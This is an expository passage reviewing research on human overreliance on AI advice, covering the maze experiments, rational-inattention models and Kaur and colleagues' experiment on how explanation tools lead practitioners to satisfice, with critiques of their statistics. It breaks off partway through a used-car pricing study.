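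The rule builds on *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020), which fixed the reward for a right answer at 1. In the paper's main example, the person never makes a mistake, the effort of solving a case cancels half the reward for a right answer, and the penalty for an error equals that reward. She still accepts the AI's answer whenever its confidence is at least 75%. Bansal and colleagues concluded that a less accurate AI could serve her better if its errors fell on the low-confidence cases, which she solves herself. They trained models with this in mind, and expected utility, calculated from the models' probabilities, usually rose. But when they counted rewards and penalties for actual decisions, the new models did worse on all four real datasets.

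### When the assumptions fail

The rule requires the person to know both probabilities. Suppose she is right 80% of the time but believes it is 90%. Her threshold becomes 80%, so she rejects an AI that is right 78% of the time and earns 3 points per decision by doing the work herself, instead of the 3.8 she would have earned by accepting. Holstein and colleagues acknowledge that effort and accuracy are hard to observe and differ between people and tasks. Bansal and colleagues also assume that the person is equally accurate on every case. A loan officer who is right about 95% of salaried applicants and 65% of self-employed ones needs two thresholds, 85% and 55%. If she uses a single threshold of 70%, based on her average of 80%, she will accept the AI's output too readily for salaried applicants and not readily enough for self-employed ones.

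The AI must also be calibrated. If it shows 75% confidence on cases where it is right only 60% of the time, the person in the example accepts its answer and earns 2 points per decision, when she would have earned 3 without the AI.

The assumption that fails most often is that she has only two actions. Usually she can also check the answer without redoing the work. Suppose a check costs *c* and always reveals whether the answer is right, and that she solves the problem herself if it is wrong. Checking then beats unchecked acceptance when

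c < (1 − P_AI) × [P_H × (γ + β) − λ]

The first factor is how often she will find an error, and the bracket is what finding one is worth to her, which is 7 points with the numbers above. If the AI is right 75% of the time, a check is worth up to 1.75 points. That is more than the effort of solving the problem herself, because a perfect check is more reliable than her own 80%. The value of a check falls to 0.35 points if the AI is right 95% of the time, and to 0.07 at 99%. So the better the AI, the less effort a check must take to be worthwhile, even though each uncaught error does as much harm as before.

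In practice, people's checks are often weak. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports an experiment on chatbot search in which 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, yet overreliance persisted. Some people checked an answer by asking the chatbot that had given it, which takes little effort but provides very little new evidence.

### The maze experiments

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports the main experimental test of this kind of reasoning. In five studies, 731 online workers decided which of four exits the path from the start of a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had managed alone in pilot studies. Participants first practised with feedback, but the researchers never told them how accurate the AI was.

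The researchers varied how much effort it took to check the AI's answer in two ways. They used mazes of 10 × 10 squares (easy), 25 × 25 (medium) and 50 × 50 (hard). They also varied the explanation, so that some people saw only the suggested exit, others saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, and others got the route as a written list of moves ("left, up, right"). Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall. People with the drawn route could find the error by following the line, while people with the list had to work out where each move led.

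The table below gives the main results. Negative numbers mean that people accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers. The estimates were published without a unit, but their size suggests that they are log-odds. The credible interval is the range that has a 95% chance of containing the true value, given the data and the statistical model.

| Comparison | Mazes | Difference in overreliance | 95% credible interval |
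|---|---|---|---|
| Medium instead of easy maze, no explanation | – | +3.97 | 2.53 to 5.48 |
| Drawn route instead of no explanation | Easy | −0.16 | −2.17 to 1.68 |
| Drawn route instead of no explanation | Medium | −0.92 | −2.08 to 0.31 |
| Drawn route instead of no explanation | Hard | −1.74 | −2.76 to −0.89 |
| Drawn instead of written route | Medium | −1.63 | −2.78 to −0.56 |
| Drawn instead of written route | Hard | −1.63 | −2.57 to −0.69 |
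| Bonus of 50 cents instead of 1 cent per correct maze | Hard | −0.93 | −1.46 to −0.41 |

The drawn route made no clear difference in the easy mazes, where people could find the exit about as quickly by themselves. It made a large difference in the hard mazes. If the estimate is in log-odds, the odds of accepting a wrong answer there were nearly six times as high without the drawn route as with it. The researchers had also expected the drawn route to have an effect in the medium mazes, but the interval for that effect includes zero. The written route did no better than giving no explanation, whatever the size of the maze. An explanation thus reduced overreliance when it made checking the answer much easier than solving the maze.

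A small follow-up with hard mazes made the errors still easier to see. For 16 people, the drawn route stopped at the wall it would otherwise have crossed, and for 15 others it turned blue from that point on. Nobody in the blue group accepted a wrong answer. This result rests on only about 45 decisions, since each person saw three wrong suggestions in the main part of the study, but it suggests that people rarely accept an error they can see.

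The pay result also fits the accept-or-solve rule. Suppose solving a hard maze takes effort worth 5 cents, and a careful person gets 95% of them right. With a bonus of 1 cent and no penalty, λ/(γ + β) is 5, which puts the threshold below zero, so she should accept any AI answer. With a bonus of 50 cents, the threshold is 0.95 − 0.10 = 85%, above the AI's 80%, so she should solve the maze herself.

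The last study measured how many credits people would give up for an explanation. Participants chose between a maze with only the AI's suggestion, for 100 credits, and one that also had an explanation, for fewer credits. The number of credits offered with the explanation changed after each choice until it settled near the point where the two options seemed equally good. People gave up about 17 more credits for a drawn route in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a drawn route than for a written one. These amounts are rough because the published formula sometimes raises the offer after a person has chosen the explanation. Someone who always chose the explanation would therefore appear to value it at about 67 credits, regardless of how much they would really have given up.

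Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is at least partly a strategic choice, but some of their evidence has other explanations. Larger mazes take more effort and also make people less accurate, and both changes give people more reason to accept the AI's answer. In the hardest mazes, many people may have been right less often than the AI, so following it made sense even if they didn't mind the effort. Every wrong answer in the experiment also had a visible flaw, whereas few real explanations expose errors this way. The researchers had first tried to test similar predictions with questions about Wikipedia passages, using one paragraph for the easy task and five for the hard one. They saw no large effect, stopped early without reporting the values, and switched to mazes. They suspect that five paragraphs were too easy to skim, which is plausible, but the supporting evidence still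 comes mostly from one unusual task.

### Explanations that cannot be checked

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an AI's explanations improve people's decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the answer, and that most explanations don't. A maze is an unusual task because it is hard to solve but easy to check. The paper compares it to NP-complete problems in computer science, for which finding a solution can take exponentially long but checking a proposed one is quick.

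Whether an explanation lets the reader check an answer depends on the question as well as the format. If an AI says Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, the reader can confirm the answer by reading that sentence. If it calls a film review positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest, because the review may end by calling the film terrible. When an AI picks the exit of a maze and shows a route to it, a valid route confirms the exit, but a route that goes through a wall doesn't prove the exit is wrong.

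To support the argument, Fok and Weld tabulated 29 results from earlier studies and checked whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The team did better in all five cases where they judged that the explanation allowed verification. It did better in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did as well with just the AI's answer and confidence score. However, Fok and Weld made these judgments themselves, after the results were known. For example, they classified Nourani and colleagues' cooking-video tool as not allowing verification, although it pointed users to the video segments behind each result. A stricter test would have other people rate each explanation before seeing the results.

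Later studies mostly had similar results. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. But they didn't help people reject wrong advice. People rejected it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference easily explained by chance. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes a large preregistered experiment in which explanations from a language model increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Overreliance was lower with citations to sources and with visible inconsistencies in the wrong explanations, both of which give a person something to check.

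Help that takes little effort to use can also make people less likely to check an answer. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared several kinds of supporting information for people judging AI-generated answers. People missed more of the AI's errors when the support was a language model's explanation that also recommended a decision. Such a recommendation is quick to read and makes deciding easier, but it doesn't make the answer easier to verify, because a person who doubts the answer has no more reason to believe the recommendation.

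The loan officer's case is harder still, because no explanation could let her verify a predicted default on the day she decides. Fok and Weld use lending to criticize the usual definition of overreliance, which judges reliance by outcomes. Two applicants can have identical files and get identical recommendations, and one may default while the other repays. By the usual definition, the officer was right to accept one recommendation and wrong to accept the other, although she had no way to tell them apart. Fok and Weld would instead call her reliance appropriate if she could expect the AI to do better than she would. By that standard, the person who is right 80% of the time and accepts the answers of an AI that is right 75% of the time relies on it too much, even on days when it makes no mistakes. The standard doesn't count the effort saved, which was that person's reason for accepting.

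Vasconcelos agrees that developers have few explanation techniques that take much less work to check than the task takes to do. "Maybe we need to build some," she said in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023).

### Rational inattention

The accept-or-solve rule treats effort as all or nothing, but the officer can also read half the file. Economists describe such choices with rational inattention, a theory in which people decide how much information to acquire, and about what, by weighing its value against the effort of acquiring it. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) gives the example of labelling an image with about 1,000 possible labels. A person learns less by considering only a few labels than by considering them all, but the effort saved may make it the better choice.

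In the usual version, the person chooses what to find out so as to maximize

expected payoff of the final decision − κ × (uncertainty before − average uncertainty after)

Here κ is the effort needed to reduce uncertainty by one unit, and uncertainty is measured by Shannon entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, summed over the possible states of the world. Entropy is zero when a person is certain and highest when every state seems equally likely. A 50–50 belief has an entropy of 0.69 and a 90–10 belief has 0.33, so moving from the first to the second takes about 0.37κ of effort.

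When an AI gives advice before a person starts investigating, it changes what is still worth finding out. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) shows that even accurate advice can then lead to worse decisions. In the paper's example, a doctor decides whether to treat patients of three types. Treatment helps mild cases a little and severe cases a lot, but harms patients for whom it is contraindicated. The doctor can't see a patient's type without investigating, which takes effort (κ = 1). The AI perfectly identifies severe cases but doesn't distinguish between the other two types. The table gives the results for 1,000 patients, using the model to calculate how many are treated.

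| | Number of patients | Benefit of treating one | Treated without AI | Treated with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 300 | +1 | 133 | 0 |
| Contraindicated | 600 | −3 | 9 | 0 |
| Severe | 100 | +3 | 86 | 100 |
| **Total benefit to patients** | | | **364** | **300** |
| Cost of investigating | | | 244 | 0 |
| Benefit minus cost | | | 120 | 300 |

Without the AI, the doctor investigates every patient to some extent, mainly because one in ten is severe and gains a great deal from treatment. This also turns up many of the mild cases. Once the AI has picked out the severe cases, only the mild ones are left to find, and they don't justify the effort. One in three of the remaining patients is mild, so knowing each patient's type for certain would gain 0.33 points on average but take effort equivalent to 0.64 points. A partial investigation isn't worth the effort either. The doctor therefore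 treats none of the remaining patients, and the total benefit to patients falls by 17.6%.

The doctor makes no mistake in this example, and she is much better off when effort is counted. The patients do worse because they don't benefit from the effort she saves. The result also depends on the chosen numbers. If getting information took a tenth less effort, she would investigate the remaining patients to some extent.

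Chen and colleagues prove that this can't happen when there are only two possible states, whatever the actions and payoffs. Their proof extends a 2024 result by Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt for two states and two actions. According to *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (2026), AI assistance in the 2024 model improves accuracy overall but can still raise error rates and lead people to put in more effort. If the loan officer cares only about whether an applicant will repay, she faces two states, and accurate advice can't make her decisions worse on average. If she also needs to know why someone might not repay, because a temporary cash shortage calls for a smaller loan and fraud calls for a refusal, she faces at least three states.

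Another of their results bears on explanations. When interpreting advice takes effort, making it easier to interpret can lead to worse decisions, because a person who takes in the advice more readily may also stop investigating for herself. These proofs establish that such cases exist, but not how common they are. To find out, researchers would have to record which files people open and which tests they order after seeing AI advice, as well as what they finally decide.

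### Satisficing or optimizing under costs

A satisficer stops searching when she reaches her aspiration level, without estimating what further search would bring. Vasconcelos and colleagues call people "satisficers" and cite Simon, but in their framework people choose the strategy with the highest value after subtracting costs. This is optimizing under costs, as are the accept-or-solve rule, rational inattention and the way the CoXAM program picks a strategy.

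Satisficing and optimizing are easy to confuse because an optimizer may also stop at a threshold. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for drafts of a letter. She can score each draft's quality on sight, and requesting another takes effort equal to 1 point of quality. An optimizer keeps asking as long as the expected improvement is more than 1 point. If scores are spread evenly between 40 and 80, she should stop at the first draft above about 71. A satisficer with an aspiration level of 71 would behave the same way. This limits what the experiment by Caplin, Dean and Martin can show, because people who stop at the first option above some level could be either optimizing or satisficing.

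Changing the pay doesn't separate the two explanations either. Someone with 50 cents at stake may calculate that checking is now worthwhile, or may raise her standard from "looks fine" to "I've followed the route to the end". The blue line in the maze has the same problem, because a person who sees the AI's route go through a wall can reject it as unsatisfactory without calculating anything.

A better test would change how much people can expect to gain from asking for another draft. Suppose the drafts have the same average quality but now range from 20 to 100, and the person knows this. Very good drafts are now more likely, so the optimizer's threshold rises to about 87, and she asks for another draft after seeing a 75 that she would have accepted before. A satisficer whose standard is 71 accepts the 75 in both cases.

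A satisficer's standard might also change with experience, as Simon expected, and researchers could look for that too. She may well lower it after a run of bad drafts. An optimizer who knows the range of drafts and can ask for as many as she likes has no reason to do so, because the next draft is as promising as ever. Participants would have to know the range for this test to work, since an optimizer who is still learning it would also become less demanding after several poor drafts.

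To study explanation displays, researchers could make every check take the same effort and vary which one is most likely to expose an error. If participants have learned that the third item on the screen usually reveals the error, an optimizer will open it first. A satisficer who reads from the top will often stop before reaching it if the first two items look acceptable.

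## An experiment with machine-learning practitioners

Machine-learning practitioners should be harder to mislead with a chart than students or online workers, because they expect data to contain mistakes and many have used explanation tools before. The computer scientist Harmanpreet Kaur studied practitioners twice, with a different group of colleagues each time. The first study observed and surveyed them, and the second was the controlled experiment introduced by the *Titanic* question.

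### What data scientists made of the charts in 2020

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) first asked six data scientists what usually goes wrong in their work. They built six of these problems into an exercise and watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company work through it. Each participant got a notebook (a document for running code and seeing the results) with a dataset, a trained model, and either GAM or SHAP charts. The data came from Adult Income, a set of 1994 US census records used to train models that predict whether someone earned more than $50,000.

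One of the six problems concerned missing ages. Programmers often fill gaps in data with the average, so the researchers replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age. The model's predicted chance of a high income then jumped at exactly 38. Four of the 11 participants found this odd. Another saw the jump and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Ten participants doubted that a model trained on 1994 incomes would work today. Only one noticed that the data listed the same kind of federal job under three names. On average, participants found about two and a half of the six problems, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Asked how confident they were that they understood the charts, they gave a rating of 5.6 out of 7.

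The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data and charts. About half saw charts with scrambled labels, so the least important features appeared most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions about it. They also rated it about as ready for deployment as the others did. Across the whole survey, about two-thirds of people rated the model above neutral.

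When the researchers asked what the score axis represented, only 5.6% of the practitioners described it accurately for the charts of individual predictions, and 1.9% did so for each of the other two kinds of chart. About half didn't understand the axes at all, and often mistook the scores for the model's predictions. People who used GAMs read the charts more accurately than people who used SHAP, and reported less mental effort.

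These results could mean that people couldn't read the charts, or that they could have worked them out but stopped at the first reading that seemed reasonable. One of the 11 complained that the charts were made for fast thinking, but that every detail in them required slow thinking. The researchers took up the second possibility in their next project. *Understanding the Limits of Human Cognition When Using Machine Learning Systems* (Rule, Conrad and Kaur, April 2022) presented the hypothesis that satisficing leads data scientists to hasty and possibly wrong conclusions.

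### Five groups and five questions

Kaur and colleagues published the full experiment in 2024. They had preregistered it, filing their plans before collecting any data. They recruited participants through social media, messaging platforms and mailing lists. They excluded 21 people who rated their machine-learning experience below 2 on a scale from 0 to 7, and seven whose written answers looked like spam. The remaining 119 had a little over three years of experience on average, and included data scientists, engineers, researchers and software developers. Each received a $25 gift card for finishing.

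Every participant worked with a survey and an online notebook. The notebook described the Adult Income data and a model trained on it, and the researchers divided participants into five groups according to what else it offered:

| Group | People | Model | Help in understanding the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 25 | Black box (XGBoost) | None ready-made; people could write or find code |
| GAMs | 24 | Glassbox | Fixed charts of the model's own curves and contributions |
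| SHAP | 25 | Black box (LightGBM) | Fixed SHAP charts |
| Explanation Dashboard | 22 | Same as the GAMs group | Microsoft's interactive tool |
| What-If Tool | 23 | Same as the SHAP group | Google's interactive tool, with SHAP values |

The interactive tools let people sort and filter the data, compare groups of records, and search for small changes that would flip a prediction. Checking the answer to the *Titanic* question means editing one person's details and seeing the new prediction, which a user can do in the What-If Tool.

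The data again contained the false ages of 38. They also included each person's education twice, once as a category and once as a number. This can make education look less important than it is, because the model may split education's weight between the two.

Participants answered five multiple-choice questions. They had to say which feature they would remove from the model, which range of ages was most likely to have a high income, what the model predicted for one person and why, why it had misclassified another, and which change would raise a third person's predicted income above $50,000. Each question had an optional hint and five answers, one of each type. The question about one person's prediction had these:

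| Type of answer | Predicted income | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Above $50,000 | Most features have a positive influence, and together they outweigh the negative ones |
| Plausible and accurate | Above $50,000 | The person's values are ones that have a positive influence in the partial dependence plots |
| Visually plausible but wrong | $50,000 or less | The intercept has a large negative influence |
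| Heuristically plausible but wrong | $50,000 or less | The person has never married |
| Inaccurate | $50,000 or less | The negative influences add up to more than the positive ones |

The intercept is the constant in a GAM's formula. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the intercept is −1.5 in log-odds, the positive contributions total +2.3, and the negative ones total −0.4. The sum is +0.4, or a 60% chance of a high income. A person who looks only at the longest bar sees −1.5 and picks the third answer. A person who believes that unmarried people tend to earn less can pick the fourth without looking at the chart. Kaur and colleagues wrote these tempting answers from their own intuitions about income, and favored the ones that practitioners had mentioned most often in pilot studies.

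### Faster and less accurate

The first two types of answer counted as correct. The researchers recorded how long people took over the five questions, how many hints they opened, and how much effort they reported afterwards on the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire.

| | Control | GAMs | SHAP | Explanation Dashboard | What-If Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (minutes) | 19.65 | 3.90 | 4.63 | 3.25 | 4.64 |
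| Standard deviation of time | 17.34 | 2.08 | 2.87 | 2.84 | 2.33 |
| Mental effort (1–7) | 4.16 | 3.29 | 3.49 | 4.47 | 4.72 |
| Hints opened (0–5) | 3.08 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 3.18 | 3.52 |
| Correct answers | 59.2% | 44.2% | 42.4% | 40.9% | 41.7% |
| *Number of answers by type:* | | | | | |
| Accurate | 69 | 39 | 32 | 27 | 21 |
| Plausible (right or wrong) | 49 | 69 | 69 | 67 | 75 |
| Inaccurate | 7 | 12 | 24 | 16 | 19 |
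| All answers | 125 | 120 | 125 | 110 | 115 |

People with any of the four tools took about a fifth as long as the control group and gave fewer correct answers, and both differences were significant for every tool. The GAMs and SHAP groups also reported less effort and opened fewer hints, as Kaur and colleagues had predicted. Some wrote that the charts agreed with common sense or confirmed what they already thought.

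People made these errors with a glassbox model too, and the GAMs and SHAP groups scored within two percentage points of each other. The advantage of GAMs in the 2020 survey was in reading values off the charts, but the later questions required more than that.

### Why the interactive tools did not help

Kaur and colleagues had expected people with the interactive tools to spend more time on the model, with little effort, and to reach more accurate answers. Instead, these people spent no more time and were no more accurate than people with fixed charts, and they reported about as much effort as the control group.

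Participants' comments suggest that their effort went into operating the tools. One What-If Tool user described "a ton of colors + words + toggles" and said getting insights from it felt like too much of a burden. An Explanation Dashboard user complained that one small change took too many clicks. Others struggled to connect information from different parts of a tool, or saw the same information in several forms and didn't know how to interpret it. Some gave up on most of the features and used the tool to confirm what they already assumed. Learning to operate a complicated tool takes effort even if the person learns nothing about the model, and these users stopped after three to five minutes. They also had the least accurate understanding of what their tools could do.

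Kaur and colleagues put these patterns into a grid with time on one side and effort on the other.

| | Little time | Much time |
|---|---|---|
| **Little effort** | Satisficing: predicted and found for fixed charts | Optimizing: predicted for interactive tools, but not found |
| **Much effort** | Surviving: found for interactive tools | Maximizing: considering all the information and alternatives |

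"Optimizing" here means staying engaged for a long time without much strain, not weighing benefits and drawbacks as in the accept-or-solve rule. The researchers had first reserved the "surviving" corner for urgent work such as emergency medicine and had not planned to test it. They describe the control group as a middle case, in which the work was hard enough to keep people reading documentation and writing code but not so hard that they gave up.

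In an April 2022 abstract, Rule and colleagues wrote that interactive features "might ultimately hinder" data scientists' ability to understand and analyze data, but the hypothesis in the 2024 paper is the opposite. They may have changed their minds during the project, and the abstract may reflect early results, since it already mentions a large experiment. The dated preregistration would show what they expected before they collected the data. This doesn't affect the comparison between tools and no tools, but whether the result for interactive tools is a surprise depends on which prediction came first.

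### Experience, usability and confidence

The researchers also looked for characteristics that went with satisficing. They present these analyses as exploratory, meant to suggest hypotheses for later work.

Neither experience with machine learning or explanation tools nor an accurate understanding of the tool being used predicted whether people satisficed. One participant in the GAMs group wrote that he had seen similar datasets before and could guess which features mattered, so experience may also give people more shortcuts. People who had spent more hours with explanation tools, or who understood their tool better, chose the visually plausible wrong answers less often, but the effect was small. Prior experience explained about 9% of the variation in how often people chose those answers, and the correlation with understanding was −0.27.

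People who found their setup easier to use reported less effort and opened fewer hints. Kaur and colleagues count both as signs of satisficing and conclude that usability can increase it. The reasoning is partly circular, because a tool that is easy to use should take less effort even for someone who uses it carefully.

Most surprisingly, people with more correct answers tended to be less confident in their answers (a correlation of −0.25) and in their setup (−0.28). They were also more inclined to think the data contained errors (0.30) and less inclined to recommend the data and model for real use (−0.28). These correlations account for only 6% to 9% of the variation.

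They may also come from how the researchers combined the groups. The control group was more accurate than the others and more cautious in its ratings. Pooling a cautious, accurate group with four confident, less accurate ones produces a negative correlation between accuracy and confidence, even if the two are unrelated within every group. Separate correlations for each group would show whether less confident people are more accurate than others using the same tool.

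In the 2020 survey, Kaur and colleagues found the opposite relationship. People who were more confident in their understanding of the charts read them more accurately (a correlation of 0.49). The survey's questions had simple answers on the chart, such as which feature was third in importance, so someone who felt sure of an answer could usually see it there. In the later experiment, three of the five answers to each question were included because they would seem right to someone, and two of those three were wrong. Confidence may be a good guide to accuracy when people can read the answer off the chart, but a poor one when some of the wrong answers are plausible.

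### The size of the effect

The paper's abstract reports that people with tools were "17% less accurate", meaning 17 percentage points. The four tool groups together got 199 of 470 answers right (42.3%), compared with 59.2% for the control group. The gap of 16.9 points is a relative fall of about 29%. On the five-question test, the average person in the control group answered about three questions correctly, and the average person with a tool slightly more than two.

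The paper also overstates how strongly the type of answer depended on the group. It measures this with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (a perfect one). For this table,

V = √(χ² / (2 × number of observations))

where χ² measures how far the counts are from what one would expect if the group made no difference. The published χ² of 51.33 comes from all 595 answers, but the paper divides by its 119 participants and reports a V of 0.47, which it calls a large effect. With 595 in the formula, V is 0.21.

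The χ² test also wrongly treats the 595 answers as independent. Each person gave five of them, and someone who misunderstands the charts will probably get several wrong for the same reason. The test therefore makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The comparison of accuracy avoids this problem because it uses one score per person, and its result can be reproduced from the published means and standard deviations.

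The paper gives an *F* statistic of 4.15 for time, but its means and standard deviations imply about 17.5. This statistic compares the differences between groups with the variation within them. If the means and standard deviations are right, the evidence that the groups differed in time is stronger than the printed figure suggests. The control group's average is only a rough guide to a typical member's time because the standard deviation is almost as large as the mean. Some people must have finished in much less than 20 minutes and others in much more.

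### How many plausible answers were right

The paper's main table counts right and wrong plausible answers together, but the accuracy scores make it possible to separate them. The control group got 59.2% of 125 answers right, which is 74 answers. Of these, 69 were of the accurate type, so the other five must have been plausible and accurate. The same subtraction works for each group. The last column shows the results expected from random clicking, given that each question had one answer of each type.

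| | Control | GAMs | SHAP | Explanation Dashboard | What-If Tool | Random clicking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible answers that were right | 5 of 49 | 14 of 69 | 21 of 69 | 18 of 67 | 27 of 75 | 1 in 3 |
| *Share of all answers:* | | | | | | |
| Accurate | 55% | 33% | 26% | 25% | 18% | 20% |
| Plausible and right | 4% | 12% | 17% | 16% | 23% | 20% |
| Plausible and wrong | 35% | 46% | 38% | 45% | 42% | 40% |
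| Inaccurate | 6% | 10% | 19% | 15% | 17% | 20% |
| All correct answers | 59% | 44% | 42% | 41% | 42% | 40% |

This agrees with the paper's own breakdown, in which a large share of the plausible answers were wrong. The control group had the worst record, with 44 of its 49 plausible answers wrong, but it had an advantage because it chose plausible answers less often.

The table also shows that more than half of the gap in accuracy between the tool groups and the control group came from answers that the researchers had not designed to be tempting. Plausible errors made up 42.6% of answers in the tool groups and 35.2% in the control group, a difference of 7.4 percentage points. Plain "inaccurate" answers made up 15.1% and 5.6%, a difference of 9.5 points. Kaur and colleagues explain the lower accuracy by saying that people with tools settled for plausible answers, but in that case most of the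 additional errors should have been plausible ones.

Random clicking would produce 40% correct answers, because two of the five options count as correct. None of the four tool groups scored significantly higher than that. For SHAP and the two interactive tools, the overall pattern of answers did not differ significantly from random clicking in a χ² test. The large number of plausible answers is also weak evidence, since three of every five options were plausible.

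People in these groups weren't necessarily guessing, because tempting wrong answers can pull the scores of people who understand some of the material down to chance. The GAMs group chose the accurate answer more often than chance, and the inaccurate one only half as often. The paper reports that people who chose plausible wrong answers mostly took the visually obvious one, whereas random clicking would divide those errors about equally between the visual and heuristic types. This is the best evidence in the experiment that people anchored on the charts. Still, participants spent 40 to 55 seconds per technical question and scored about 40%, so some may have just been trying to finish.

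### Was it satisficing?

Kaur (2023) wrote in *H. Kaur defense flyer*, a summary of this research, that explanation tools "exacerbate the application of bounded rationality". The experiment can show whether tools make people settle for less, but not whether people are boundedly rational, since Kaur and colleagues hold that everyone always is. To conclude that the tools do have this effect, one has to accept time, effort, hints and wrong answers as signs of satisficing, and each of these has other possible causes.

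Time is the weakest sign, because the control group had to find code, write or adapt it, run it, and fix it when it failed. Even the partial dependence values came as raw numbers that they had to plot. It is therefore unclear how much of the extra 15 minutes went into thinking about the model. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that when recording time, they found it particularly hard to include the data exploration before each answer. They think the coding partly helped because it kept people involved enough to look at the results carefully.

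Other studies suggest that the time people spend on a chart is a poor measure of how carefully they read it. In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023), people who took longer to answer questions about SHAP plots were not significantly more accurate, although people who took longer with written versions of the same information were. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) reports that fraud analysts reviewed transactions faster with explanations than with the data alone and that their accuracy did not change significantly, so people who work faster have not always lowered their standards.

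A satisficer with a fixed standard would also stop sooner when acceptable-looking answers appear sooner. Simon's house seller sells earlier if a good offer comes on the first day, although her aspiration level is the same. In the experiment, a chart may have supplied the first candidate answer in seconds, while someone in the control group needed several minutes of work to get one, so both could have followed the same stopping rule. This explanation fits Simon's theory well, and the chart would still have caused the early stop, but we can't infer a lower standard from a short time.

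Reported effort didn't track accuracy either. The What-If Tool group reported the most effort and got 42% of answers right, while the GAMs group reported the least and got 44%. To fit both results into their grid, the researchers have to interpret high effort as productive work in the control group but as frustration in the interactive groups. They concede that how they designed and explained the study may have affected effort and hints, but they doubt it because participants commented favorably on the combination of survey and notebook.

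Participants had little financial reason to be careful, since wrong answers didn't reduce their $25 payment. Under the accept-or-solve rule, a participant who cared only about money should have picked something quickly, with or without a chart. Kaur and colleagues agree that bonuses for accuracy might improve performance, citing the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, but they think the bonuses would have to be quite large for people with full-time jobs.

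Low pay alone can't explain the difference between the groups, because everyone received the same amount. Someone in the control group could have clicked through the questions in three minutes, yet the average was nearly 20. Perhaps people without a chart kept working because nothing on the screen looked like an answer, which would fit the satisficing account. Or perhaps those who wanted a quick $25 quit when they saw an empty notebook, leaving a more patient control group. The researchers were worried enough about dropouts from this group to add code and links to its hints. The paper doesn't report how many people in each group started and quit. The final groups were similar in size, which is some evidence against uneven dropout, but only if the researchers assigned similar numbers to each.

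The control group also had access to some explanations. For the question about one person's prediction, the tool groups saw a chart of the contributions beside the question, while the control group could open a hint to see it. Control participants opened three of the five hints on average, and some used an explainer that the researchers had linked to. The experiment is therefore closer to a comparison between charts shown automatically and charts people have to open. This could support the researchers' view that some effort keeps people engaged. But the answer about the intercept was tempting mainly to people who had a chart in front of them, and control participants who skipped the hint didn't see the long bar that could mislead them. Results from this question can show that a chart draws people to a particular mistake, but not how often charts cause mistakes on questions that weren't designed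 to elicit them.

The most serious alternative is that people misread the charts. Someone who studies every bar but mistakes the scores for the model's predictions can reach the same wrong answer as someone who glances at the longest bar. The 2020 survey makes this likely, since at most 5.6% of people could accurately describe the score axis on any type of chart. The charts can also mislead a careful reader. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), SHAP drew long bars even when every feature contributed little. Some people who used it said that the inconsistent scale had fooled them, and that they needed more time to find out how much each feature really contributed.

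Misreading would also explain why so many of the additional errors were of the "inaccurate" type. In the question about one person's prediction, the inaccurate answer said that the negative influences added up to more than the positive ones. People might choose it after adding the bars incorrectly, which takes more work than looking at the longest bar. People with more experience and better understanding avoided the visually plausible mistakes. This fits both misreading and satisficing, because they would be better at reading charts and might also know not to trust a first glance.

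To separate the two explanations, researchers could teach half of the participants to read the charts and test them until they pass. If these participants still choose the answer about the intercept after a few seconds, misreading isn't the reason. Recording which charts people open, and in what order, would show whether they stop at the first answer that looks acceptable. A bonus for accuracy could then show whether they stop because further checking isn't worth the effort.

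A multiple-choice test is also quite different from a practitioner's normal work, as Kaur and colleagues say. They note that practitioners use many different tools in their own ways, and that the results might change with another task, other questions or a narrower group of participants. One registered experiment, *No, this is not how it’s supposed to be*, uses a more realistic task, in which professional software developers build a model that estimates property prices, some using ready-made explanation tools. The researchers measure how well the finished models predict.

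## Why explanation displays can encourage shortcuts

The experiment with practitioners couldn't show why the ready-made charts misled people, but other research suggests several possible reasons. People may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. They may read one prominent bar instead of adding up all of them, or feel reassured by a long, fluent paragraph. They may also focus so much on the explanation that they miss an error in the case itself.

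### Accepting more answers and judging them better

An explanation can make people accept more of an AI's answers. It can also make them better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, which researchers call discrimination. Either change can improve people's final decisions, so better decisions don't prove that people have become better at spotting mistakes.

The experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* shows the difference. The researchers gave 240 people in Germany and Austria the photographs, specifications and asking prices of 16 used cars, and asked whether each price was reasonable or too high. Everyone also saw an overall verdict from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model. Three independent car experts had determined the correct answers, and the researchers chose the cars so that the AI was correct on 75% of them. Half the participants got a short written explanation of the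 verdict. In a separate split, half saw two more verdicts, one based only on the photographs and one only on the specifications.

With two possible answers, a person can be correct only by accepting a right verdict or rejecting a wrong one. If she accepts a share *x* of the right verdicts and rejects a share *y* of the wrong ones, then

share of correct decisions = 0.75*x* + 0.25*y*

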